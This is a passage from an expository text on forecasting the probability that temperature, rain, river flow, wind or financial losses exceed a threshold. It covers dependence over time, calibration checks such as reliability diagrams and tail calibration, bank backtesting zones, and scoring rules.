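The single-step distributions do not restrict C. Suppose two days each have a 5% chance of being hot. Under the copula min(u₁, u₂), their temperatures rise and fall together, and the chance that neither day is hot is 95%, so P is 5%. Under the copula max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0), the temperatures move in opposite directions and that chance is 90%, so P is 10%.

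Better daily forecasts therefore can't determine the weekly probability on their own. They are enough to calculate some other quantities, such as the expected number of hot days and the expected total rainfall, because expected values add up even when the days depend on each other.

Few forecasting models supply the joint distribution across time steps that this probability requires. Of the 53 time-series models in the survey by Perez-Diaz and colleagues, 11 produce joint paths, seven produce a parametric distribution for each step, and the rest give quantiles or point forecasts. The count of 11 may be slightly low, because the survey lists DeepAR as parametric, although it can generate paths by feeding each sampled value back into the model. Amazon's first Chronos model also sampled paths, but its successors, including Chronos-2, switched to quantiles, which made them faster and more accurate.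 The older model may therefore be better for a user who needs the probability of exceeding a threshold at any time in a week.

### Simulating whole paths

With joint paths, the estimated chance is the fraction of paths that pass the threshold at any time in the period. If 4 of 50 simulated weeks do, the estimate is 8%, with the same sampling error as any other count. A weather ensemble provides such paths if the user keeps each member's days together. A statistical model can generate them by drawing a value for day 1, then one for day 2 given day 1, and so on.

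The dependence between days is easily lost by accident. If software draws 50 samples separately for each day, joining the first sample for Monday to the first for Tuesday produces a path in which the days are independent. A path with a value only every three hours can also miss a short peak between those values.

### Adding dependence to daily distributions

If only the daily distributions are available, the forecaster can add a copula. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution:

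1. For past forecasts, find each outcome's position in its forecast distribution, Fₖ(Yₖ), and convert it to a standard normal value.
2. Estimate the correlations between these values for different days ahead.
3. Draw normal values with those correlations, and convert each one to a number Uₖ between 0 and 1.
4. Count the path as an exceedance if Uₖ is above Fₖ(t) on any day k.

These correlations are between the forecast errors, not the temperatures. Temperatures on neighbouring days are strongly correlated partly because the days fall in the same season, but the forecast already accounts for the season. Using the correlation of the raw temperatures would therefore overstate the dependence between days and make P too small.

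The Gaussian copula also has a weakness at high thresholds, where the dependence between days fades. With a correlation of 0.5, if one day exceeds a level it had a 5% chance of exceeding, another day has a 24% chance of exceeding its own 5% level. For levels with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded, this conditional probability is only 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the levels rise. Under a Student t copula with the same correlation and 4 degrees of freedom, it levels off at about 25%. It is hard to check which copula is more suitable, because the data contain even fewer pairs of extreme days than single extreme days.

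Reordering avoids choosing a formula. In ensemble copula coupling, the forecaster draws as many values from each corrected daily distribution as the raw ensemble has members, then arranges them in the raw ensemble's order. Suppose three members have these temperatures:

| Member | Raw, day 1 | Raw, day 2 | Corrected, day 1 | Corrected, day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
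| B | 30 | 33 | 32 | 36 |
| C | 32 | 31 | 36 | 33 |

The corrected values are 30, 32 and 36 for day 1 and 31, 33 and 36 for day 2. Member C was warmest on day 1 and member B on day 2, so C receives 36 on day 1 and B receives 36 on day 2. Two of the three paths therefore exceed 35°C. If C had been warmest on both days, only one path would have, although the daily distributions would be the same. The method is simple, but it copies any error in the raw ensemble's dependence. The Schaake shuffle takes the order from past observations instead. This helps if the ensemble's dependence is poor, but it does not account for the current weather.

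### Totals and long runs

Dependence has the opposite effect on totals. Suppose a portfolio's daily loss is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2%. The variance of the five-day loss is the sum of the five variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between days. The chance of losing more than 10% over the five days is then:

| Correlation between all pairs of days | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of losing more than 10% |
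| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 15.9% |

A modest positive correlation between days nearly quadruples the probability of a bad week. Assuming independence when days are positively correlated therefore underestimates that probability, though it overestimates the probability of at least one bad day. Adding the daily quantiles doesn't give the quantile of the total. The five daily 95th percentiles add up to 16.4%, but with independent days the 95th percentile of the total is 7.4%.

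Assuming independence also understates the chance of long runs of exceedances. If pollution has a 30% chance of exceeding a legal limit on each of four days, the chance that it exceeds the limit on all four is 0.8% if the days are independent, but can be as high as 30% if they are dependent.

### When will the first crossing come?

Let K be the day of the first exceedance. K is later than day k exactly when the first k days all stay at or below the threshold, so

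P(K > k) = P(Y₁ ≤ t, …, Yₖ ≤ t).

The probability that the threshold has not been crossed by a given time is a survival function for the waiting time until the first crossing, whereas the earlier survival functions were for the level. With simulated paths, the forecaster records when each path first crosses the threshold. The fraction of paths that cross within the period estimates the chance of exceeding the threshold in that period.

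The hazard hₖ is the chance of crossing the threshold on day k if it has not been crossed on any earlier day. Multiplying the factors (1 − h₁), …, (1 − hₖ) gives P(K > k), the chance of no crossing in the first k days. If days are independent, the hazard equals the daily exceedance probability. When weather persists, a cool Monday makes a hot Tuesday less likely. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the hazard on day 2 is 4.0%, compared with a daily exceedance probability of 5%.

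In *Survival Analysis as a Risk Stratification Tool for Threshold Exceedance Forecasting*, Marinos, Karvounis and Athanasiadis directly model the time until the threshold is exceeded, using methods from medical statistics such as random survival forests. They apply the approach to simulated data and food recalls. It needs no copula, but a model trained on one threshold can't be used for another.

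Forecasts with a fixed horizon leave some crossing times unknown. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives the example of a river forecast that runs for 168 hours. If a forecast path stays below the major flood level, we know only that its crossing time is more than 168 hours. We can't calculate an average crossing time without assuming what happens later, and averaging only the paths that cross would make floods seem to arrive too soon. Some quantiles can be calculated without that assumption. If 30% of paths cross within the 168 hours, the forecaster can give the time by which there is a 10% or 25% chance of flooding, but not the median.

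*On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts*, by Reggiani, Biondi and Todini (2024), applies these ideas to the River Po in Italy. They used 1,628 forecasts, each with 16 ensemble members and covering 96 hours in three-hour steps. They transformed the flows to follow a normal distribution, then fitted a joint normal distribution to the observations and forecasts at all 32 steps. The chance of a flood warning within the 96 hours is one minus the probability that the flow stays at or below 4,000 m³/s at every step.

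Repeating the calculation for the first three hours, the first six hours and so on gives a cumulative probability that never falls. The first crossing is most likely when this probability rises fastest. In the forecast issued at 09:00 on 29 November 2012, most of the probability of a first crossing was around 45 hours ahead, when the river did cross the warning level. This is only one flood, so it is weak evidence for the method. Across all the forecasts, modelling the dependence over time also reduced the root mean square error of the predicted flow 48 hours ahead from 236 to 215 m³/s.

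### Exceedance over many years

For yearly maxima, independence is often a reasonable starting point. If a level has probability p of being exceeded in any year, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Return period (years) | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 18% | 45% | 64% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 475 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 19% |
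| 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

A house built at the 100-year flood level thus has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Earthquake engineers usually start from the other end, with a tolerable risk over a building's life. If R is the chance of an exceedance in n years, the return period is

T = 1 / (1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)).

For the common design standard of "10% in 50 years", this gives a return period of about 475 years, a figure calculated from the round values of 10% and 50 years.

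Uncertainty about p makes the years dependent, even if floods in different years are independent for any given p. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, with an average of 1%. The chance of at least one exceedance in 100 years is then 18% or 84%, which averages 51%, compared with 63% if p is known to be 1%. The analyst should therefore calculate the long-period probability for each plausible set of parameters and then average the results, rather than put the average p into the formula.

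Trends usually matter more. If p changes from year to year, the chance of at least one exceedance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If p rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 30 years, the chance of at least one exceedance is 36%, compared with 26% if p stays at 1%. If p falls from 1% to 0.5%, the chance is 20%. For a normal distribution, warming that raises the mean by just over a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to double p from 1% to 2%. With a trend, "the 100-year level" has to refer to a particular year, so the probability over the whole design life is a clearer number to report.

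### Hurricane wind-speed probabilities

The US National Hurricane Center publishes the chance that a place will have sustained winds of at least 34, 50 or 64 knots at some time in the next five days. The lowest of these speeds marks a tropical storm and the highest a hurricane. The Center gets the probabilities by simulating paths. Hurricanes weaken over land, which makes it difficult to write formulas for the errors in their strength, as CIRA's *Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probabilities* explains. (CIRA is the research institute in Colorado that helped to develop the model.)

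*Improvements to the Operational Tropical Cyclone Wind Speed Probability Model*, by DeMaria, Knaff and colleagues, describes the procedure. The model starts from the official forecast and adds errors drawn at random from the previous five years of forecasts to produce 1,000 plausible tracks, with a maximum wind speed along each. A simpler statistical model then estimates how far the 34-, 50- and 64-knot winds extend from the storm's centre in each direction. For each of these speeds, the probability at a place is the share of the 1,000 storms whose winds of that speed reach it during the period.

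The errors are correlated over time within each simulated storm. A storm that is to the right of its forecast track after 48 hours will probably still be to the right after 60, and independent errors would make the simulated track zigzag. Since 2010, the size of the track errors has depended on how much several weather models disagree about the storm. For one forecast of Hurricane Gustav in 2008, when the models mostly agreed, this change raised the five-day probability of 50-knot winds by up to about 10 percentage points near the forecast track and lowered it by up to about 7 points further away.

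The Center calculates cumulative probabilities, for the first 6 hours, the first 12 hours and so on, and incremental ones for each 6-hour window. Adding up the incremental probabilities would overstate the five-day risk, because a storm that brings strong winds for 12 hours counts in two or three windows. The Center's forecast cone has a related limitation, because each circle used to draw it contains two-thirds of recent track errors at one forecast time (National Hurricane Center, 2026). The two-thirds applies to each time separately, not to the whole track.

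Adding randomly sampled past errors to a single official track works less well when the storm could take one of two distinct routes. The *TCCP v2.5 Release Notes*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describe an alternative system called FHLO that takes its tracks from global weather ensembles and can represent both routes.

The Center is moving in a similar direction. *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, a presentation by Center staff members Hogsett and Santos, lists three changes to the current model for 2026: smoother tracks, random variation at the start of the forecast, and the use of wind-field forecasts. A successor, planned for operation in 2028 after a public trial in 2027, will still simulate 1,000 storms but will map their winds every 5 km instead of every 50 km. It will also use ensembles and AI models to adapt the error distributions to each storm.

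## How can one tell whether exceedance probabilities are calibrated?

A single outcome can't show whether an exceedance probability was right. If the forecast chance of passing 35°C was 2.3% and the temperature reached 36°C, the forecaster may have made a mistake, or an event with a 1 in 44 chance may have happened. We can only judge a collection of forecasts together with their outcomes, and the judgment depends on how closely we require the two to agree.

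### From matching totals to matching whole distributions

The weakest requirement concerns totals. Write P = 1 − F(t) for the exceedance probability in a given forecast. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, call

P(Y > t) = E[P]

the weak occurrence condition. It requires the event to happen as often, overall, as the forecasts give on average. To check it, add up the forecast probabilities and count the exceedances. If 1,000 daily forecasts add up to 23 expected exceedances and 40 occur, the occurrence ratio is 40/23 = 1.7, so the event was underforecast.

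Totals can match because errors cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance on 500 days and an 18% chance on another 500, and each group has 50 exceedances. The forecasts add up to 10 + 90 = 100, which is exactly the number observed, but both probabilities are badly wrong, since the event happened 10% of the time in each group. A stronger condition rules this out by comparing only forecasts with the same probability:

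P(Y > t | P) = P.

Even this can hide an error. A normal forecast with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C gives a 2.3% chance of passing 35°C, and so does one with mean 33°C and standard deviation 1°C. If the two are equally common, and the temperature passes 35°C on 4% of days with the first forecast and 0.6% of days with the second, the average is still 2.3%. The strongest of these conditions therefore compares outcomes with the entire forecast distribution:

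P(Y > t | F) = 1 − F(t) for every t.

Statisticians call this auto-calibration. It is hard to check because most forecast distributions are issued only once. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) proposes formal tests, but a test that rejects a forecast doesn't necessarily show what is wrong with the forecast. Most forecasters instead check weaker conditions that every auto-calibrated forecast must meet.

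A forecast can satisfy any of these conditions without being informative. In a stable climate, if a forecaster issued the climatological distribution for Trieste every summer, the forecasts would be auto-calibrated even if the forecaster knew nothing about the coming season.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram shows whether events happen as often as forecast. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast probability. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, while points below it indicate that the event happened less often than forecast.

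*Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) shows how ignoring dependence over time can make exceedance probabilities poorly calibrated. A neural network forecasts the chance that rain over six hours exceeds 0.25 mm. When it gave a 90% chance 12 hours ahead, the rain exceeded that amount about 90% of the time. When a simpler method that treated the six hours as independent gave a 90% chance, the rain exceeded that amount only about 77% of the time at 12 hours ahead and about 71% at 48 hours ahead.

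Each diagram applies to one threshold, and a forecast that is reliable for 0.25 mm may be unreliable for 10 mm. Diagrams for high thresholds are hard to read because nearly all the forecasts fall in the bottom left corner. If a bin contains 500 independent, calibrated forecasts of 2%, we expect 10 exceedances with a standard deviation of 3.1, so an observed frequency of 1.4% or 2.6% would be unremarkable.

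A reliability diagram can also change with the choice of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted the same 92 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equally wide bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin didn't remove the instability, partly because many forecasts can share the value at a bin boundary.

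### CORP: letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The method's only assumption about the curve's shape is that the true frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises. They call the method CORP, short for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

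*Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* sets out the algorithm. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, and give each one its outcome, 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, pool the two groups and replace their values with the average. Repeat until the values never decrease. With eight forecasts, the result might be:

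| Forecast probability | Exceeded? | CORP estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | no | 0 |
| 10% | no | 0 |
| 20% | yes | 1/3 |
| 30% | no | 1/3 |
| 40% | no | 1/3 |
| 60% | yes | 1/2 |
| 70% | no | 1/2 |
| 90% | yes | 1 |

The exceedance at 20% is followed by a non-exceedance at 30%, so the algorithm pools them and gives both the value 1/2. The non-exceedance at 40% has the value 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the group and lowers the average to 1/3. The same thing happens at 60% and 70%. Each group is in effect a bin, and its estimate is the observed frequency in that bin.

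For the raw European ensemble at Niamey, CORP pooled the forecasts in which 9 to 20 of the 52 members had rain. These forecasts gave probabilities of 17% to 38%, but rain fell only 12.5% of the time. CORP also pooled the forecasts in which 21 to 42 members had rain. These gave probabilities of 40% to 81%, and rain fell 48.1% of the time. The ensemble overforecast rain, and within each of these ranges a higher forecast probability didn't reliably mean that rain was more likely.

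*Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that isotonic regression, which assumes a monotone curve, gives suboptimal results if the true curve falls anywhere. This matters less for diagnosis because a falling stretch appears as a flat segment, which *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains is itself a sign of miscalibration. But small samples also produce flat segments, as the table of eight forecasts shows, so the diagram needs to show how much variation to expect by chance.

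CORP diagrams use a consistency band to show how much the curve could vary by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. The software repeatedly simulates outcomes from the forecast probabilities and redraws the curve each time. A 90% band contains the middle 90% of these curves at each forecast probability. If the real curve leaves the band, chance is a less plausible explanation for its departure from the diagonal.

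CORP's estimates are still imprecise when there are few forecasts. When the forecasts take only a few distinct values, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it does for a simple count. When they vary continuously, it shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts instead of four. Still, in the simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP had smaller errors than binning at every sample size, except when the true curve was nearly flat.

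### The PIT histogram, and what a flat one can hide

A reliability diagram checks one threshold at a time, whereas the probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution. The PIT value is F(Y), the position of the outcome in its forecast distribution. If the forecast is normal with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C and the temperature reaches 33°C, the PIT value is 0.84. For calibrated continuous forecasts, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. (If the forecast gives positive probability to a single value, such as zero rain, the analyst draws the PIT value at random from the range that the CDF jumps over.)

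The shape of the histogram helps show what is wrong with the forecasts. If they are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in the tails of the forecast distributions and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, it has a hump in the middle. If they are consistently too low, it slopes upwards.

A flat PIT histogram doesn't establish that the exceedance probabilities are right. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show why with an "unfocused" forecaster, an example that goes back to Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery. In the simplest version, Y is uniform between 0 and 1. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two forecasts, uniform on −1 to 1 or uniform on 0 to 2. With the first forecast, the outcome is always in the upper half of the distribution, so the PIT value is uniform between 0.5 and 1. With the second, it is uniform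 between 0 and 0.5, so the combined histogram is flat even though both forecasts are bad.

At a threshold of 0.9, the true chance of exceedance is 10%, but the forecaster gives 5% or 55%, depending on the coin. The average forecast is 30%, three times the true chance.

The same thing can happen with more realistic distributions. Suppose the temperature is normal with mean 31°C and standard deviation 2°C. The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of this distribution and a copy shifted by 2°C, again choosing up or down by coin toss. The PIT histogram is flat, but the forecast chance of passing 35°C is 9.1% when the shift is up and 1.2% when it is down. These average 5.1%, while the true chance is 2.3%.

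The histogram misses this because it pools outcomes by their percentile in each day's forecast, and a fixed threshold falls at a different percentile each day. A temperature of 35°C might be the 60th percentile of one forecast and the 99.9th of another, so errors at 35°C are spread across the histogram, where other errors can offset them. Wide bins can also hide errors, since a histogram with ten bins puts everything above the 90th percentile into a single bar.

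A PIT histogram restricted to days when the temperature passed 35°C has to use each outcome's position within the part of the predictive distribution above 35°C. With ordinary PIT values, even a perfect forecast would look miscalibrated, because selecting days with high outcomes pushes the values towards 1.

### Tail calibration

That position is the excess PIT:

Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) = 1 − S(Y)/S(t), for Y > t.

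If the temperature reaches 36°C in the running example, S(36) is 0.0062 and S(35) is 0.0228, so Z is 0.73. The day was hotter than 73% of the forecast outcomes above 35°C.

Allen and colleagues use the excess PIT to define tail calibration, which has two parts. The forecasts must get the occurrence of exceedances right,

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1,

and also their severity,

P(Z ≤ u | Y > t) → u for every u between 0 and 1,

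as t rises towards the highest value that Y can take. The occurrence condition uses a ratio because the difference between two tiny probabilities is always tiny, even if one is ten times the other. The severity condition requires the excess PIT to be uniform.

With n forecasts F₁, …, Fₙ and outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, we estimate the occurrence ratio as

(number of yᵢ above t) / (sum of 1 − Fᵢ(t)),

and plot a histogram of the excess PIT values. A single curve can combine the two checks. For each u, count the exceedances with an excess PIT of at most u, and divide by the expected number of exceedances. The curve should follow the diagonal. If it ends at 1.5 instead of 1, there were 50% more exceedances than forecast.

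No finite sample reaches the limit in the definition, so analysts check calibration at several high thresholds. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* drops the limit and applies both conditions at a fixed threshold, which suits a user interested in a particular threshold.

The unfocused forecaster fails both parts. At a threshold of 0.9 the occurrence ratio is 1/3, and it falls towards zero as the threshold approaches 1. When the forecast is uniform on 0 to 2, its tail above 0.9 extends to 2 but the outcomes stop at 1, so the excess PIT never rises above 0.09. Half of all exceedances therefore have an excess PIT below 0.09, and the rest have values spread evenly from 0 to 1.

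Checking severity alone can miss errors in the exceedance probabilities. Suppose a forecaster issues the same distribution every day, with exactly twice the true probability of exceeding each high threshold. The factor of two cancels in S(Y)/S(t), so the excess PIT is uniform, but the occurrence ratio is 1/2.

The opposite case is the "misinformed" forecaster, who gets the occurrence ratio exactly right at every threshold and still fails. Each day has its own rate Δ₁, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance γ, and Y is exponential with that rate. The forecaster issues an exponential distribution with a different rate, Δ₂, drawn independently from the same gamma distribution. Averaging over the rates gives the same generalised Pareto survival function for outcomes and forecasts:

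P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)] = (1 + γt)^(−1/γ).

The forecaster has the right collection of forecasts but issues them on the wrong days. Very large outcomes come mostly from days when Δ₁ is small and the true distribution is wide, but the forecasts for those days are no wider than usual. With γ = 1/4 and a threshold of 20, outcomes above the threshold exceed it by 8 on average, while the forecasts imply an average excess of about 1.3. As the threshold rises, nearly all the excess PIT values move towards 1.

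A reliability diagram would also detect the misinformed forecaster. This forecaster's probabilities are unrelated to the outcome, so the event happens equally often whatever the forecast, and the curve is flat. The diagram is therefore worth drawing even if the occurrence ratio is 1.

If a forecaster always issues the same distribution, an occurrence ratio that tends to 1 is enough for tail calibration. The severity condition adds a further requirement only when the forecast changes from case to case, as most useful forecasts do.

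A forecast can also pass a pooled check but be wrong for a recognisable group of cases. In a simulation of a million outcomes, Allen and colleagues compared a forecaster who knew each day's rate with one who always issued the climatological distribution. Both were tail calibrated across all cases, but only the informed forecaster was calibrated within each of three groups defined by the rate. With real forecasts, the rate is unknown, but we can split the cases by season, location or any other information available in advance.

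### Heavy rain in central Europe

Allen and colleagues then applied these checks to 81,548 pairs of one-day-ahead rain forecasts and outcomes for 112 stations in central Europe. The forecasts were issued daily in 2017 and 2018. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past observations, so about 400 outcomes should exceed 15 mm.

They compared four forecasts:

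- The raw 51-member ECMWF ensemble.
- A smoothed ensemble, which replaces the members with a logistic distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation as its location and scale.
- EMOS with a logistic distribution.
- EMOS with a GEV distribution.

The last three were censored at zero. Allen and colleagues fitted the EMOS parameters for each station by minimising the CRPS over 20 years of past forecasts.

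The raw ensemble was too narrow and tended to forecast too much rain, and its calibration worsened as the threshold rose. Smoothing improved the tail but made the overall calibration worse. The ordinary PIT values of the logistic EMOS forecast looked good, but its tail was too light, so it was unreliable for heavy rain. The GEV version looked calibrated both overall and in the tail. The logistic version's average CRPS was about 1% better, so a forecaster who compared only that score would have chosen it.

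The evidence for the GEV is less clean than the plots suggest. Allen and colleagues used a binomial test for the number of exceedances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the excess PIT, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and a uniform one. At 10 and 15 mm, the other three forecasts failed both tests decisively. The GEV had these p-values:

| Threshold | Occurrence test | Severity test |
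| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

At the usual 5% level, the GEV fails one of the two tests at every threshold. The high severity p-value at 15 mm may mean that the GEV fits better further into the tail, or only that there are fewer exceedances to reveal a problem. An appendix repeats the analysis with a separate threshold for each station and describes the tails of the post-processed forecasts as clearly too light. The study is strong evidence against the logistic tail, but weaker evidence that the GEV tail is right.

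Using a more flexible model doesn't guarantee tail calibration. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tested parametric distributions, neural networks that output distribution parameters, and generative models on UK wind speeds. None was tail calibrated when trained in the standard way.

### Backtesting a bank's loss limit

Banks have especially little data for checking their exceedance probabilities. A backtest of a one-day 99% value at risk counts the days on which the loss exceeded that value, which regulators call exceptions. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

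If exceptions are independent, their number has a binomial distribution, and the chance of five or more from a correct model is 10.8%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives this figure along with the corresponding probabilities for models that are wrong. The Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, sorts results into green, amber and red zones. Its tables imply the following chances of landing in each one:

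| True daily chance of an exception | Expected exceptions | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A bank that exceeds its limit twice as often as stated still has a 44% chance of a green result. Starting the amber zone at four exceptions would reduce that chance to 26%, but would also flag 24% of correct models. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so it uses three zones. The amber zone starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%.

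The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* uses the zones to set a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. Banks count exceptions using both their actual results and the results they would have had without trading during the day, and must report the larger number. A day with missing data counts as an exception.

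Individual trading desks have looser limits. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year. By the Committee's figures, a desk that has exceptions at the 99% level on 5% of days on average, five times too often, would still pass the first test 52% of the time.

### How many exceedances are enough?

To turn the binomial calculation into a formal test, we compute the probability of a result at least as extreme under a correct model. For seven exceptions in 250 days, that probability is 1.4%, which is fairly strong evidence that the limit is too low. Five exceptions are weak evidence, because they are only 2.6 times as probable when the true chance of an exception on a given day is 2% as when it is 1%.

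When the forecast probability changes from day to day, the count is no longer binomial. If the forecasts p₁, …, pₙ are correct and the outcomes are independent, the number of exceedances has

mean = sum of pᵢ, variance = sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

With 1,000 forecasts all close to 2.3%, we expect 23 exceedances with a standard deviation of 4.7, so any count from 14 to 32 is consistent with calibration.

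As with counting ensemble members, measuring the occurrence ratio of a rare event to within 10% requires about 100 expected exceedances. That means 10,000 days, or 40 years of trading, for a 1% daily probability, and 10,000 years for a 100-year flood at one site.

A longer backtest helps when the events aren't too rare. Over 1,000 trading days, a rule that rejects a 99% limit after 16 or more exceptions would reject a correct model about 5% of the time. It would miss a model whose true exceedance probability is 2% only about 15% of the time. But the bank's model and portfolio may have changed a lot over those four years.

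Severity is even harder to check, because only the exceedances contribute. With 20 exceedances, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects uniformity at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the empirical and uniform distribution functions exceeds about 0.29. The test could therefore easily miss a forecast tail that is much too heavy, such as one for which 75% of the excess PIT values fall below 0.5 instead of 50%.

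Many users respond by checking a lower threshold, where exceedances are more common. This is sensible, but forecasts that are calibrated at the 95th percentile may not be calibrated at the 99.9th, as the logistic rain forecasts illustrate.

### Neighbouring places and days

Weather studies get larger samples by pooling many locations, but a storm that exceeds the forecast in one town will probably also exceed it in the next. Pooled forecasts therefore contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

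Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, measured how much dependence between grid cells reduces the effective sample size for 90% prediction intervals of temperature on a global grid. The share of the globe where the temperature fell within its interval varied more from day to day than it would if the cells were independent. After allowing for the unequal size of the cells, independence would have given an effective sample size of about 1,660, but the variation matched that of 432 independent cells for forecasts one day ahead and 256 for ten days ahead. These figures are for intervals, and the reduction for exceedances of a high threshold could be larger or smaller.

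The misses also clustered in time. A miss followed another miss at the same place 20% of the time for one-day forecasts and 44% for ten-day forecasts, compared with about 11% when the days were shuffled. If the clustering in the ten-day forecasts fades by a constant factor each day, the 1,086 daily forecasts for a cell are equivalent to only about 500 independent ones.

For a forecast several days ahead, some clustering is unavoidable. Ten-day forecasts issued on consecutive days share nine days of unpredictable weather, so even an ideal forecaster's errors would be correlated. By contrast, exceptions to a bank's one-day limit are independent if the model is correct, because a correct model uses everything known the day before. If yesterday's exception made another more likely today, the model would already have raised the limit. A run of exceptions is therefore evidence against the model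 even when the yearly total, which is all the Basel zones use, is acceptable.

Most standard tools assume independence. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that meteorologists developed statistical inference for reliability diagrams on that basis, and the consistency bands in CORP make a similar assumption. Ignoring positive dependence makes the bands too narrow and the p-values too small. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) confirmed this in simulations, where a test that ignored the correlation rejected too many reliable ensembles and a version that accounted for it gave correct p-values.

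A simple remedy is to resample the data in blocks. Mariya drew 30-day blocks and kept all the grid cells together, so that each resampled dataset had much the same dependence as the original. Resampling individual forecasts would have broken up the storms and heatwaves and made the results look more certain than they were.

The tests in the European rain study assumed independent pairs, although the 112 stations often share the same weather. If dependence reduced the effective sample to a quarter of its nominal size, the standard error would double, and the GEV's p-value of 0.04 for occurrence at 15 mm would rise to about 0.3.

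## How should competing exceedance forecasts be scored and ranked?

To rank two forecasters, we give each forecast a penalty that depends on the stated probability and on what happened. We then average each forecaster's penalties over the same cases and prefer the forecaster with the lower average. Calibration checks can't provide this ranking, because a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative.

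### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the forecast probability that Y exceeds t, and let o be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual penalties are

Brier score: (p − o)²

logarithmic score: −log p if o = 1, and −log(1 − p) if o = 0.

If the temperature has a 2.3% forecast chance of passing 35°C and does so, the Brier score is 0.95 and the logarithmic score is 3.8. If it stays below, the scores are 0.0005 and 0.023.

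Both scores are proper, so honest forecasts do best on average. To see why, suppose the true chance is q. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the minimum is at p = q. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected score with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q. The absolute error |p − o| isn't proper. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), so whenever q is below one half, a forecast of zero gives the smallest expected error.

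For rare events, the two scores differ greatly in how much they penalise an error. If the true chance is 0.001, a forecaster who always gives the same probability does worse than one who always gives 0.001 by these amounts:

| Probability always forecast | Increase in expected Brier score | Increase in expected logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | infinite |
| 0.0005 | 0.025% | 2.4% |
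| 0.002 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 85% |

Doubling the forecast probability of a rare event, or setting it to zero, barely changes the Brier score. The logarithmic score changes much more, but that doesn't make the error easier to detect. If one forecast is always 0.001 and the other always 0.002, the difference in their average scores over a given number of cases depends only on how many exceedances occur. If 0.001 is correct, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error after about 16,000 independent cases with the Brier score and about 20,000 with the logarithmic score.

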